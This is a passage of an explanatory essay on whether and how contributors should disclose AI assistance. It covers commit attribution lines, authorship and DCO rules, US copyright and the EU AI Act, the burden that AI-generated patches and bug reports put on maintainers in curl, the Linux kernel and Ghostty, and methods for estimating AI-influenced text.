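| Cursor, editor and command line | "Made with Cursor" | Yes, separately for each |
| Cursor, cloud agents | The agent as author, the user as co-author | Not with the editor's setting |
| VS Code | None | Yes |
| Crush | Co-author line | Yes, including to "Assisted-by:" |

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, does not mark AI-assisted commits by default because of a dispute in spring 2026. In March, Microsoft added an optional setting that credited Copilot as co-author. In April, it switched the setting on for everyone without a release note. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the credit appeared even on commits by developers who had disabled the AI features. VS Code added it after developers had finished the commit message, so they could not delete it before committing. One developer discarded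 Copilot's suggested message, wrote his own and still found Copilot credited. Dmitriy Vasyura, the engineer who had approved the change, apologised, and Microsoft switched the setting off and fixed the faulty detection of AI use.

Cursor's users had a similar argument in *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, after an update began adding a line to commits that named Cursor as a co-author. A member of staff explained that users could turn it off. Several users called the line marketing, and one faced an evening of amending commits one by one. Others defended it. One user would have been embarrassed to see it on a pull request to a sceptical project, but still thought that provenance mattered and that a properly designed record should be difficult to switch off.

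Automatic lines take no effort from the contributor, and the tool can record exactly which model it is running, which a person may not remember. Better detection and a switch from "Co-authored-by:" to "Assisted-by:" could resolve most of the complaints about false and misplaced credit. VS Code's mistake would have done much less harm if the line had appeared in the message editor, where developers could have deleted it.

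A harder problem is that the line may record who made the commit rather than who wrote the code. A programmer who writes a function by hand and asks Claude Code to commit it gets the label, but she may not get it if Claude Code writes the function and she commits it herself. The line also leaves out what the tool was used for and how much it did, so a contributor still has to supply the details a reviewer would find most useful.

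A missing attribution line does not show that no AI was involved. In *TIL*, VelvetShark explains how to switch off Claude Code's attribution and calls the tool's help "your little secret". VelvetShark also notes that a settings file in a project's repository applies to everyone who uses Claude Code on that project. Maintainers could use such a file to replace the default attribution with "Assisted-by:", or to remove it where the project bans trailers. They would need a separate arrangement for each other tool, and none would cover code that someone pastes in from a chatbot.

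## Authorship, responsibility and copyright

Authors have to answer for their work, so journals don't accept an AI as an author. Many software projects likewise allow only a person to certify a contribution. That person is responsible whether or not she declares her AI use, so supporters of disclosure have to show what else a declaration achieves. Some of their arguments concern review and others concern copyright.

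### Why an AI can't be an author

Medical journals mostly follow ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, which sets four conditions for authorship. An author must meet all of them:

1. She contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. She drafted the work or critically reviewed its intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
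4. She agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

An LLM can plausibly do the work described in the first two criteria. It can also write "I approve this version", but nobody can hold it to that approval. ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. COPE adds that an AI is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. If a paper turns out to contain invented data, the journal can question the authors and their university can discipline them, but neither can do much to a chatbot.

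Disclosure covers contributions that authorship rules leave out. Under ICMJE's rules, someone who only helped with the writing is not an author, and the authors thank them in the acknowledgements. Authors report an AI's help with writing in the same section. Analysing data could help a person qualify as an author, but if an LLM did the analysis, readers learn of it only from the methods section.

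The philosopher Neil Levy thinks this reasoning proves too much. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many human authors can't answer for their papers either. In a large medical study, the statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and the doctors at one hospital may know nothing about the data from another. Sometimes nobody understands the whole paper. Levy sees three ways out:

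- Journals could drop accountability as a condition, in which case some AIs may already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify many people and leave some papers with no author at all.
- They could make each author accountable only for her own part.

Levy is right that the fourth condition is unrealistic if it means that every author can personally defend every result. ICMJE's wording allows a weaker reading, in which authors must only make sure that someone looks into problems. Levy rejects this as too easy, since a research coordinator with no part in the science could do it. But that coordinator would still fail the first condition. An AI fails on either reading, and also under Levy's third option, because it can't take responsibility even for its own part. The case for excluding AI therefore requires only that authors answer for at least part of the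 work.

### What the Developer Certificate of Origin asserts

The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, which contributors affirm with a Signed-off-by line, has four clauses. The first three are alternatives that describe where the code came from, and the fourth always applies.

| Clause | What the contributor certifies | Difficulty with AI output |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | I created at least part of this and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence | She may not know whether the output copies someone else's code |
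| (b) | This is based on earlier work that, to the best of my knowledge, has a suitable licence, and I have the right to submit it | She usually can't tell which earlier work the output draws on |
| (c) | Someone who certified this gave it to me, and I haven't changed it | An AI can't certify anything |
| (d) | I understand that the contribution and my sign-off are public and that the record is permanent | None |

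Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the sign-off and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing the generated code and checking that it complies with the licence.

The maintainers of QEMU, the machine emulator, concluded that contributors couldn't honestly sign off on AI-generated code. The patch that introduced their ban, QEMU's *docs*, said contributors could not credibly claim compliance with clause (b) or (c) while there was no consensus on the licensing of such code. It also noted that AI vendors, who say there is no problem, have a conflict of interest.

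That leaves clause (a), which naturally fits a contributor who wrote some of the patch herself. She can truthfully say that she created it "in whole or in part", but it is harder for her to assert that she has the right to submit the rest. If the model has reproduced somebody's protected code, she may not have that right, however carefully she worked. Clause (a) also lacks the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge", which appears in clause (b).

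Developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, argued about this in early 2026. Matteo Collina had used Claude Code to build a virtual file system of nearly 19,000 lines. He disclosed this in the pull request and added, "I've reviewed all changes myself." Another collaborator questioned whether such code could meet the DCO and started a petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*. According to Collina's *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), the objector compared the AI to `cp -rf`, a command that copies files. Using that command to copy incompatibly licensed code into a project breaks the rules, even though the command is only a tool.

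The comparison with `cp` shows that calling something a tool doesn't settle where its output came from, but it doesn't show that LLM output is usually copied. `cp` always copies from a source the user chose, whereas an LLM copies occasionally and with no indication to the user. The objector's stronger point was that the person who signs bears the burden of proof.

Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* gives the best-known argument that AI-assisted work can meet the DCO. Red Hat, a software company that acknowledges its commercial interest in AI, argues that contributors have always signed off on routine code that copyright doesn't protect, so the DCO can't require every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. It requires contributors to believe, after reasonable care, that they have the right to submit the work. Red Hat also said it had seen no credible evidence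 that widely used coding tools systematically reproduce substantial parts of their training data. Collina reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which is responsible for Node.js, consulted lawyers and also concluded that AI-assisted work can meet the DCO.

These are legal opinions, not rulings, and they answer one half of QEMU's objection better than the other. In a May 2026 proposal in *docs/devel* to relax the ban, Bonzini (2026) acknowledged that projects accepting AI code had not yet run into serious legal trouble, but maintained that the DCO is about the legal right to submit code, not creative expression, and that care and oversight are not a practical protection against accidental copying. This seems right, because a reviewer can read a function line by line and find every bug without recognising that it came from someone else's program. Software that compares output with public code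 is more likely to detect copying, and the OpenInfra Foundation tells contributors to turn on such features where available.

### What a declaration adds to responsibility

Kernel developers, like journal authors, are responsible for their work whether or not they disclose AI use, because their sign-off also covers generated code. If disclosure is meant to establish who is responsible, the critics are right that it adds nothing.

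Supporters reply that reviewers need to know beforehand whether work has been checked, as well as who is to blame if it fails. Bonzini argues that with AI-assisted patches, a reviewer "can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line". Collina, whose own declaration had started the Node.js dispute, still favoured requiring such declarations for a similar reason.

Making someone responsible for a work also has less effect in practice than in principle, particularly in software. A researcher has an employer and a reputation in her field, but a contributor with a new GitHub account can disappear the day after the merge, leaving the maintainer to fix any bugs.

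This is a good reply, but it is about information rather than responsibility, so it depends on what the declaration says. "Assisted-by:" looks the same on a patch whose author checked every line and on one whose author checked nothing. Collina suggests better questions, all of which a contributor could answer without mentioning AI: whether they understand the code, can explain its design, can respond to feedback without asking the AI again, and could maintain it in a year.

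Disclosure affects responsibility when several people share it. ICMJE expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to have confidence in each other's work. If one of them secretly had an LLM write the analysis, the others are vouching for it without knowing how it was produced. A maintainer who passes on a patch under clause (c) of the DCO is in a similar position, because she relies on the first contributor's certification. In both cases, colleagues who are about to put their own names to the work need the disclosure most.

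A label may also prompt contributors to check their own work. QEMU's proposal puts an "AI-used-for:" line just above the sign-off, partly to remind them what the sign-off means.

### Human authorship in US law

In the United States, copyright protects only works with a human author. In the leading case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The ruling therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the human-authorship requirement in a later case.

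Thaler's case offers little guidance on a programmer who directs and edits an AI's output. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed work that combines human and AI contributions in its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Launches New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2023) explains that a complex work that a system produces from a prompt alone gets no protection. A person who modifies, selects or arranges the output can have copyright in what she added.

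It remains unclear how much creative direction makes a person the author of AI-generated work. Jason Allen is asking a federal court to make the Copyright Office register a picture he made with Midjourney, an image generator, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and that Midjourney determined how they were expressed. The case was still pending when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* described it in July 2026. The ruling will probably be the first to address how much direction is enough, and it should matter to programmers who write detailed instructions and let an LLM write the code.

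Applicants for copyright registration must tell the Copyright Office if a work contains AI-generated material, and must disclaim any that is "more than de minimis", meaning more than a trivial amount. They must also update pending applications and correct existing registrations. The government says Allen could have registered his own edits if he had disclaimed the rest, which he refused to do.

If the programmer with the 300-line patch wanted to register it, she would disclaim the 100 lines of generated tests and claim the lines she wrote by hand. The LLM's outline of the design probably wouldn't reduce her claim, because copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. Linebender's rule would still require her to declare the outline. She has no duty to the Copyright Office unless she applies for registration.

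### Whether unlabelled AI code weakens a licence

The Linux kernel is licensed under a version of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone can change the code, but those who distribute a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. Copyright makes this condition enforceable, because a company that breaks the terms loses its permission to copy the code, and a copyright holder can sue. Nobody can bring that claim over code that has no copyright holder.

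LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post written after kernel developers moved to drop their disclosure rule, argues that unlabelled AI code will make the GPL unenforceable in the United States. It reasons that AI output has no copyright, that an owner must disclose the AI-generated parts of a work to get protection for the rest, and that nobody will be able to identify those parts without labels.

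The second step is wrong because copyright protection and registration are separate. Under US law, a person has copyright in original code as soon as she saves it. She has a duty to disclose when she applies to register the code, and she discloses to the Copyright Office, not in the commit message. Copyright protects code that a person wrote but not code that an LLM wrote on its own, whether or not the code is labeled.

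Missing labels could still cause problems with evidence. The owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. A developer who kept no record of her AI use might struggle to say which parts are hers. But she needs only her own records, because kernel developers or their employers generally keep the copyright in their code, and each owner can sue separately. A company that copied the whole kernel would also be copying three decades of code written before ChatGPT.

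The claim would be true of a program made up mostly of AI output, with too little human work to protect. The cause would still be the lack of a human author, not of a label. Red Hat accepts that a copyright and licence notice may be inappropriate on a file written entirely by AI, at least until people have added enough to it. For a repository of such files, it suggests a licence with almost no conditions, such as the Unlicense.

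A company that wanted to avoid the GPL could even use public "Assisted-by:" trailers to look for code that it might copy freely. It would risk copying some human-written lines too, because a trailer covers a whole commit.

Projects with permissive licences, which already let companies use the code in closed-source products, have much less at stake. The OpenInfra Foundation, whose projects use such a licence, tells contributors that public-domain code is compatible with every open-source licence. It is more concerned that the provider of an AI tool might claim rights over the output, and asks contributors to check the tool's terms of use.

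### Finding code after a ruling against a model

The other copyright argument for labels is that a court might rule against a particular model, and projects would then need to find the code it had generated. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026) recalled this during a July 2026 debate about the kernel's rule as one of two reasons for recording which tool a developer had used. The second was that a model might turn out to produce a particular kind of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether either reason would prove useful. He was replying to Christian Brauner, a developer who thought disclosure requirements were useless and wanted to drop them all.

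The argument needs a ruling that a model's output infringes copyright. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright cases in that month alone, but many of these suits are about whether a developer could lawfully copy books, articles or images to train a model. A developer that loses such a case may owe a great deal of money, but the ruling wouldn't by itself mean that a function the model wrote is an illegal copy.

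A project would have to act if a court found that the output itself infringed copyright. The ruling would more likely concern one passage that closely matches someone's program. The owner would identify the passage, so the project could find it without labels. Labels would then help the project check what else came from the same model.

They can do that only if they name the model, which not every project requires. QEMU's proposed label, for example, records what the AI was used for but not the name of the tool.

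Incomplete labelling is a bigger limitation. Corbet found 706 commits with "Assisted-by:" trailers in an early test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, which implies some 14,000 commits. He did not know how many had involved an LLM. If the true share was 20%, only a quarter of the AI-assisted commits would be labelled, and about 2,100 others would be among the 13,400 without a label. A project ordered to remove everything from one model would also have to investigate the unlabelled commits, with no indication of which were AI-assisted.

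Partial labels are more useful for security. If a model often makes the same mistake, maintainers can study the labelled commits to learn what the mistake looks like, then search all the code for it, labelled or not. Copied code is harder to find this way because each passage may come from a different program. Red Hat's *Accelerating open source development* mentions that labels can also help a project learn over time which AI tools work well for it, which doesn't require complete records either.

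QEMU's proposal relies mainly on limiting where AI code can go. It would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which the project could remove fairly easily. Using AI for core code, which other code depends on, would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that exception. He argued that if the aim is to limit the damage from a copied passage, the whole project should enforce the limit and no single maintainer should be able to waive it. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code too specific to QEMU to be a copy of anything.

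Bonzini gave the example of code that a person designs and writes, and that an AI then adjusts repeatedly as the kernel features it relies on change. No label could neatly separate the human's work from the AI's. If a project limits where AI code may go, it doesn't need to know which model wrote what. But like labels, these limits fail if a contributor puts generated code in the core without saying so.

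### Laws that require labels

US copyright law requires disclosure only from people who register a work. It doesn't require a programmer to label a commit or a researcher to add a statement to a paper.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output, including text, in a way that software can detect. This duty does not apply to the person who submits the work, and tools that assist with standard editing are exempt. Separately, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial.

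This second duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay part of Article 50 would have given providers more time to meet the first duty for systems already on the market.

Few contributors will have to comply with the second duty. Most source code isn't text published to inform the public. A paper on vaccine safety could be, but Article 50 exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A journal article will normally meet both conditions. A preprint is less certain to meet them because it is posted online without peer review. Its author can probably rely on the exemption if she checked the text and takes responsibility for publishing it, but not if she posted a chatbot's draft unread.

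## Whether disclosure eases the load on reviewers

A declaration of AI use saves a reviewer time only if it gives her information she would otherwise have to get by reading the work. A specific declaration can do that. But it doesn't reduce the number of contributions waiting for her, and if few contributors declare AI use, she can infer almost nothing from the absence of a declaration.

### Quick to write, slow to review

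To submit a patch to an open-source project, a programmer used to have to understand some of the code, write a change and get it to run. This work unintentionally filtered out many people who weren't serious. An LLM can now produce a finished-looking patch in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether it is right. In their *Governance ai policy*, the maintainers of webpack, a tool that bundles code for websites, call unreviewed LLM output an "extractive contribution" because it extracts design and review work from them. The maintainers of Immich, a photo-storage program, ask people not to send LLM-generated pull requests at all. Their reason, quoted by Hora and Robbes, is that such code needs a lot of back-and-forth.

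Linebender's policy describes a less obvious burden on reviewers. Maintainers tend to give detailed feedback to people who have evidently worked hard, and LLMs are good at imitating the signs of hard work. A maintainer can therefore spend hours advising someone who put very little time into the patch.

A declaration could help with both problems. From it, the reviewer could learn which mistakes to expect and how much teaching is likely to help the contributor. For example, the commit message for the 300-line patch said that an LLM had outlined the design and generated the tests. A reviewer who reads that knows to ask whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong, and whether anyone thought about the limit of five retries. She wouldn't know to ask either question from "Assisted-by:" alone.

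In February 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also writes software, introduced a policy requiring contributors to disclose their use of LLMs, understand the code they submit, and write comments and documentation themselves. It explained that LLM code mostly looks human but often has hidden bugs, which makes it exhausting to review, especially for small teams. If contributors don't understand their code, maintainers can end up rewriting it instead of reviewing it. The EFF told contributors that disclosure would "help us spend our time wisely".

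Most of the benefit of that policy probably comes from requiring contributors to understand their code. A maintainer who sees a declaration can tell that she may have to rewrite the patch, but a contributor who can answer her questions saves her that work. The EFF also rejected a complete ban as impractical to enforce because so many people use LLMs. A disclosure rule is hard to enforce for the same reason, since anyone who could hide AI use under a ban could also leave out a declaration, but it at least lets honest contributors keep using LLMs.

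### The load in 2025 and 2026

Some of the clearest figures come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Starting in 2019, the project paid people who found security flaws in it. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* reports that this bug bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. ("Slop" means low-quality AI output.) In October 2024, the security team had to read about six reports to find one real vulnerability. During 2025 that rose to more than 20, as people sent in flaws that an LLM had made up.

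The false reports looked professional. One described a vulnerability in a nonexistent function, `curl_mfprintf`. Another concerned a function the developers had deleted a decade earlier. According to codenote, experts spent hours reading, testing and rebutting such reports.

Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, ended its payments for security reports in January 2026, and the project threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. It moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, but soon called this a mistake and returned on 1 March, still without rewards (curl, 2026). According to codenote, the slop had visibly subsided by April. This suggests the money had attracted much of it, but curl had also begun to rely on reporters' reputations, so the two effects are hard to separate.

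Declarations would probably not have done as much. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. An "AI used" label would not have distinguished these from the invented ones. By early 2026 almost every incoming report seemed to come from an AI, so nearly all of them would have carried the label. The security team of Django, a toolkit for building websites, asks reporters to disclose AI use and to verify that the flaw can be reproduced. Only the second requirement would have stopped the report about `curl_mfprintf`.

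In the Linux kernel, AI patches added to reviewers' already heavy load. In September 2025, Lorenzo Stoakes (2025), who reviewed changes to the kernel's memory management, described the latest development cycle as "very very exhausting" and suggested finding a way to ask people to slow down. The following April, David Hildenbrand proposed a documentation note saying that memory-management developers didn't want LLM-generated content from people unfamiliar with the details, "as it shifts the real work onto reviewers". Stoakes (2026), in *docs/mm*, approved the change.

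In November 2026, Stoakes stopped reviewing most patches outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his message, in which he blamed "the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series" (sets of related patches). Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes an estimate of the problem's size, based on impression rather than a count, as "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds suggested that same month that the worst might be over.

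The kernel had a disclosure rule for much of 2026, and Stoakes still ran out of time. This is weak evidence against disclosure, because developers labelled only a small share of patches and nobody knew how many others involved AI. But Stoakes said he wanted a more manageable inbox, and even an accurately labelled patch adds as much to it as an unlabelled one.

### Ghostty's three sets of rules

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty and uses AI daily to work on it, introduced a rule on 19 August 2025 that contributors must disclose AI assistance. freetonik's *GitHub Discussion on Requiring AI Tool Disclosure for Code Contributions* preserves part of his explanation. He wrote that in a perfect world, AI assistance would produce work as good as any human's or better, but in many cases it was producing slop. He mainly blamed inexperienced people who used AI without reviewing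 its output, and called disclosure "a common courtesy".

Hashimoto also had a more personal reason for wanting disclosure, quoted in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. He liked to coach inexperienced contributors until their work was good enough to merge, but he saw no need to make that effort "if it's just an AI on the other side". Disclosure would help him decide when to give less of his time. That is a sensible use of it, but a beginner who wants his help has a reason not to disclose AI use.

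Within weeks, about half of all Ghostty pull requests included a disclosure, according to SpecStory. SpecStory sells software that records AI coding sessions, so it has an interest in such stories, but the figure is plausible for a project whose creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, openly uses AI. The share is far higher than in journals, and it means that many contributors were willing to follow the rule. But with half of the queue marked "AI used", Hashimoto could not use the label to tell which of those pull requests were bad. He told SpecStory that he didn't care what the AI had said and wanted to see the contributor's thinking, including the prompts, decisions and corrections.

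The second set of rules came on 22 January 2026. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*, Hashimoto, posting as mitchellh (2026), wrote that coding agents had removed the effort that used to limit bad contributions, and that the number of bad ones had grown "by 10x if not more". He called the new policy "an anti-idiot stance" rather than an anti-AI one. It allowed outsiders to use AI only for work on issues that the maintainers had already accepted. Maintainers would immediately close any other AI-generated pull request and ban people who sent bad AI work.

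Ghostty's AI policy still required outsiders to disclose AI use but exempted maintainers, on the grounds that they had shown good judgement. When one person asked whether contributors should have to name the model as well as the tool, Hashimoto replied that he mainly needed to know that someone had used AI. He planned to require full transcripts, matched to the changes in the code, once enough tools could produce them.

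In February 2026, Ghostty added a system in which maintainers vouch for newcomers. It works as follows, according to Ghostty's contributor guide and mitchellh (2026), in *Vouch*, the description of the software behind it:

1. A newcomer opens a discussion and briefly describes what she wants to change and why. She must write this herself, without AI.
2. If a maintainer approves, he replies with `!vouch`, and the software adds her username to a text file.
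3. When she opens a pull request, the software looks for her name in the file. If it isn't there, the pull request closes automatically.
4. If she repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work, the maintainers can "denounce" her. Her name goes on a public list, and bots close whatever she submits afterwards.

People who contributed before the system existed must also ask for a vouch. Other projects can import Ghostty's lists of vouched and denounced users, so a reputation earned in one project can count in another. Hashimoto describes the software as experimental.

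Hashimoto kept the disclosure rule and expanded its use, so this history doesn't prove that disclosure failed. Under the January policy, maintainers can close AI-assisted pull requests that aren't for accepted issues, but without declarations they would have to guess which pull requests used AI.

His estimates don't show that bad contributions increased after August 2025 either. He told SpecStory that he had received about one bad pull request every six months before AI and now seemed to get one every other week, a thirteenfold increase. In January he put the increase at tenfold or more. Both are rough impressions that compare the present with the time before coding agents, and neither separates the months before the disclosure rule from those after it.

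The history shows that disclosure wasn't enough for this maintainer, even though contributors responded well to it. His main complaint in January was the quantity of bad work. A declaration arrives with a pull request that somebody already has to deal with. The vouch system stops strangers before they submit one, so a maintainer has to read only a short message, not a patch. It also applies whether or not the stranger mentions AI. Someone the maintainers had denounced could open a new account, but nobody would have vouched for it.

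Vouching may deter a careful programmer who wants to fix one bug, because she has to introduce herself and wait. An LLM can also write the introduction, in which case maintainers again have to recognise undeclared AI text.

### What a missing declaration tells a reviewer

A reviewer can infer more from a missing declaration when more of the contributors who use AI declare it. Suppose 40 of a project's 100 contributions involved AI. If 10 of those 40 are declared, 30 of the 90 undeclared contributions involved AI, or about 33%. The reviewer would have put the chance at 40% before looking for a declaration, so not finding one barely changes her estimate. If 35 of the 40 are declared, only 5 of the 65 undeclared contributions involved AI, or about 8%, and a missing declaration is fairly good evidence that the contributor did not use AI.

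| Declared, out of 40 that used AI | Contributions without a declaration | Of these, used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 10 | 90 | 30 (33%) |
| 20 | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| 35 | 65 | 5 (8%) |

In general, if a share *a* of all contributions used AI and a share *d* of those declare it, the share of undeclared contributions that used AI is *a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*). This share rises with *a*, so a project needs higher compliance to keep it from rising as AI becomes more common. If 80 of 100 contributions used AI and seven in eight of those declared it, as in the last row, 70 would have a declaration, and 10 of the other 30 would have used AI. Heavy use is no longer unusual. Hora and Robbes cite estimates that put the adoption of coding agents on GitHub at close to 30%, and at 76% in new projects.

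Partial disclosure can leave a project worse off than no disclosure if reviewers read unlabelled contributions less carefully. In the example with 10 declarations, a reviewer who skims everything unlabelled will skim 30 AI-assisted contributions. Without a disclosure rule, she might have read them all with some suspicion.

She also cares more about whether anyone checked the work than about whether AI was involved. Suppose people checked everything except the output in 12 of the 40 AI-assisted contributions. The value of the label then depends heavily on who uses it.

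| Who declares | Unchecked work among declared | Unchecked work among undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 contributors, with careful and careless ones equally likely to declare | 3 of 10 (30%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| 10 contributors, all but one of them careful | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| 35 contributors, including all 28 careful ones | 7 of 35 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

In the first case the label is useful, even though only a quarter of AI users declare. A reviewer who looks harder at the 10 labelled contributions is three times as likely to find unchecked work there as elsewhere. In the second case the same number of people declare, but she ends up looking harder at the slightly safer group. The second case is probably closer to what happens in a project with many strangers, because someone who doesn't read the AI's output may not read the contribution rules either. Torvalds similarly said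 of the kernel's rules in January 2026 that such documentation is for good actors.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the more hopeful view. In September 2025, contributors to mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, discussed AI use in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). Chris Henson said he appreciated seeing that Claude had co-authored a commit. He agreed that this shouldn't count against the work, but added that he "can't help but notice correlations with quality".

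If he was right, reviewers could learn something useful from the label, but perhaps not about AI in general. Claude Code adds its co-author line by default, so the labelled commits come from people who let the agent make the commit and then left the line in. These people may be less careful than those who use a chatbot for advice and write the code themselves. Henson could not compare the labelled commits with unlabelled AI-assisted ones, because he had no way to identify the unlabelled ones.

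Comparing how many declared and undeclared pull requests a project accepts would not isolate the effect of disclosure. People who declare may be more honest or more experienced than people who don't, and they may use AI for larger changes. The undeclared group includes both hidden AI use and work done without AI. Reviewers may also reject declared work because of the label, which would make it look worse than it is. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give all reviewers the same AI-assisted patches, hide the declarations from a random half of the reviewers, and measure how long each group took and how many planted bugs it found.

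### Judging work on quality alone

Some developers think that none of this matters, because a reviewer has to judge the work itself. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether it is important to identify AI patches if people really care about their quality. Stenberg has said that bad reports have the same effect whether a human or an AI produced them. Hashimoto says he just wants good contributions, however people make them.

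In *Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, Levin (2025) argued that people send patches and AI doesn't send them on its own, so distrusting a patch because of AI means distrusting the person who sent it. In his view, this amounts to saying, "I didn't even look at your patch because I don't trust you".

This is a strong argument about the final decision. A project gains nothing by rejecting a correct, well-tested and easily maintained patch because of how someone wrote it. But a reviewer has to read a patch to learn whether it is correct, and must decide beforehand how closely to read it. In a project as busy as the kernel, no one can give every line the same attention, so reviewers rely on clues, the most important being who sent the patch. Al Viro, another kernel developer, thought it was sometimes right to distrust the person, and answered Levin by naming two contributors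 he considered impossible to reason with.

A declaration of AI use is a fairly weak clue compared with a contributor's record. *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* reports that kernel developers had been receiving many LLM-assisted patches, mostly from people they didn't know. Large sets of LLM-assisted patches from two established and respected developers got a rather different reception. A label alone would not have separated these patches from the others, since all of them involved LLMs. A declaration probably helps most when the reviewer knows the contributor slightly, well enough to believe what he says about his use of AI but not well enough to predict the quality of his code.

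Knowing that an AI wrote a contribution can also matter when the work is good. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the drawing tool tldraw, used an AI agent that posted rough issues to the project's GitHub page. Outsiders gave these to their own AI tools and sent back plausible but misdirected pull requests. According to codenote, Ruiz asked why he should let outsiders write the code when that had become the easiest step. Similarly, the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, say that if they needed AI-written pull request descriptions, they would rather generate them themselves. A maintainer who learns that a stranger's 2,000-line patch came from a single prompt may reasonably close it without judging its quality, ask for a description of the problem, and run the prompt herself.

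## How many contributors disclose

A reviewer can draw a conclusion from a missing declaration only if most contributors who use AI declare it. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know how many contributions carry a declaration and how many involved AI. They can count the declarations, but they have to estimate AI use because some contributors don't disclose it.

Many studies report how many contributors disclose AI use but not how many use AI. If 6% of a journal's submissions declare AI use, every AI user has complied if only 6% of the authors used it, but only about one in eight has if half of them did.

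### Estimating how much text AI has influenced

LLMs use some words more often than people do, including ordinary ones such as "these" and "potential". One paper with "these" in it proves nothing, but if the word suddenly becomes more common across thousands of papers, researchers can work backwards from the increase:

1. They choose a word that LLMs favour and count how many papers contained it in each year before ChatGPT.
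2. They extend that trend to the present. This gives *h*, the share of human-written papers that would contain the word today.
3. They have an LLM write or edit some papers and count how many contain the word. This gives *m*, the share for AI-influenced papers.
4. They count the share of today's real papers that contain it, *q*.
5. They solve for *s*, the share of today's papers that AI influenced.

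Today's papers are a mixture of the two kinds, so *q* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sm*. Solving for *s* gives *s* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human-written abstracts and 40% of LLM-edited ones, and now appears in 19% of all abstracts. Then the LLM-edited share is *s* = (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.30, or 30%. Out of 100 abstracts, 7 of the 70 human-written ones and 12 of the 30 LLM-edited ones would contain the word, for a total of 19.

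The same 100 abstracts show that the method can estimate that about 30 authors used an LLM, but can't identify them. An editor who accused every author who used the word would wrongly accuse 7 people and miss 18 of the 30 who used an LLM. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) presents the method as a way to avoid classifying individual documents. AI detectors do try to classify them, but have their own problems.

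In practice, researchers use the counts of many words at once. Liang et al. (2025) developed the version of this method that most later work uses, and estimated that LLMs had modified up to 22% of computer science papers but no more than 9% in mathematics and the *Nature* journals. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) describes the calculation. Researchers use the word counts to work out how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it and if an LLM had, then find the mix of the two sources that makes the whole text most probable. The method's error was below 3.5% in earlier tests, according to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026).

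Step 3 is the weakest because the researchers have to guess which models and prompts real authors used. Two groups that analysed computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

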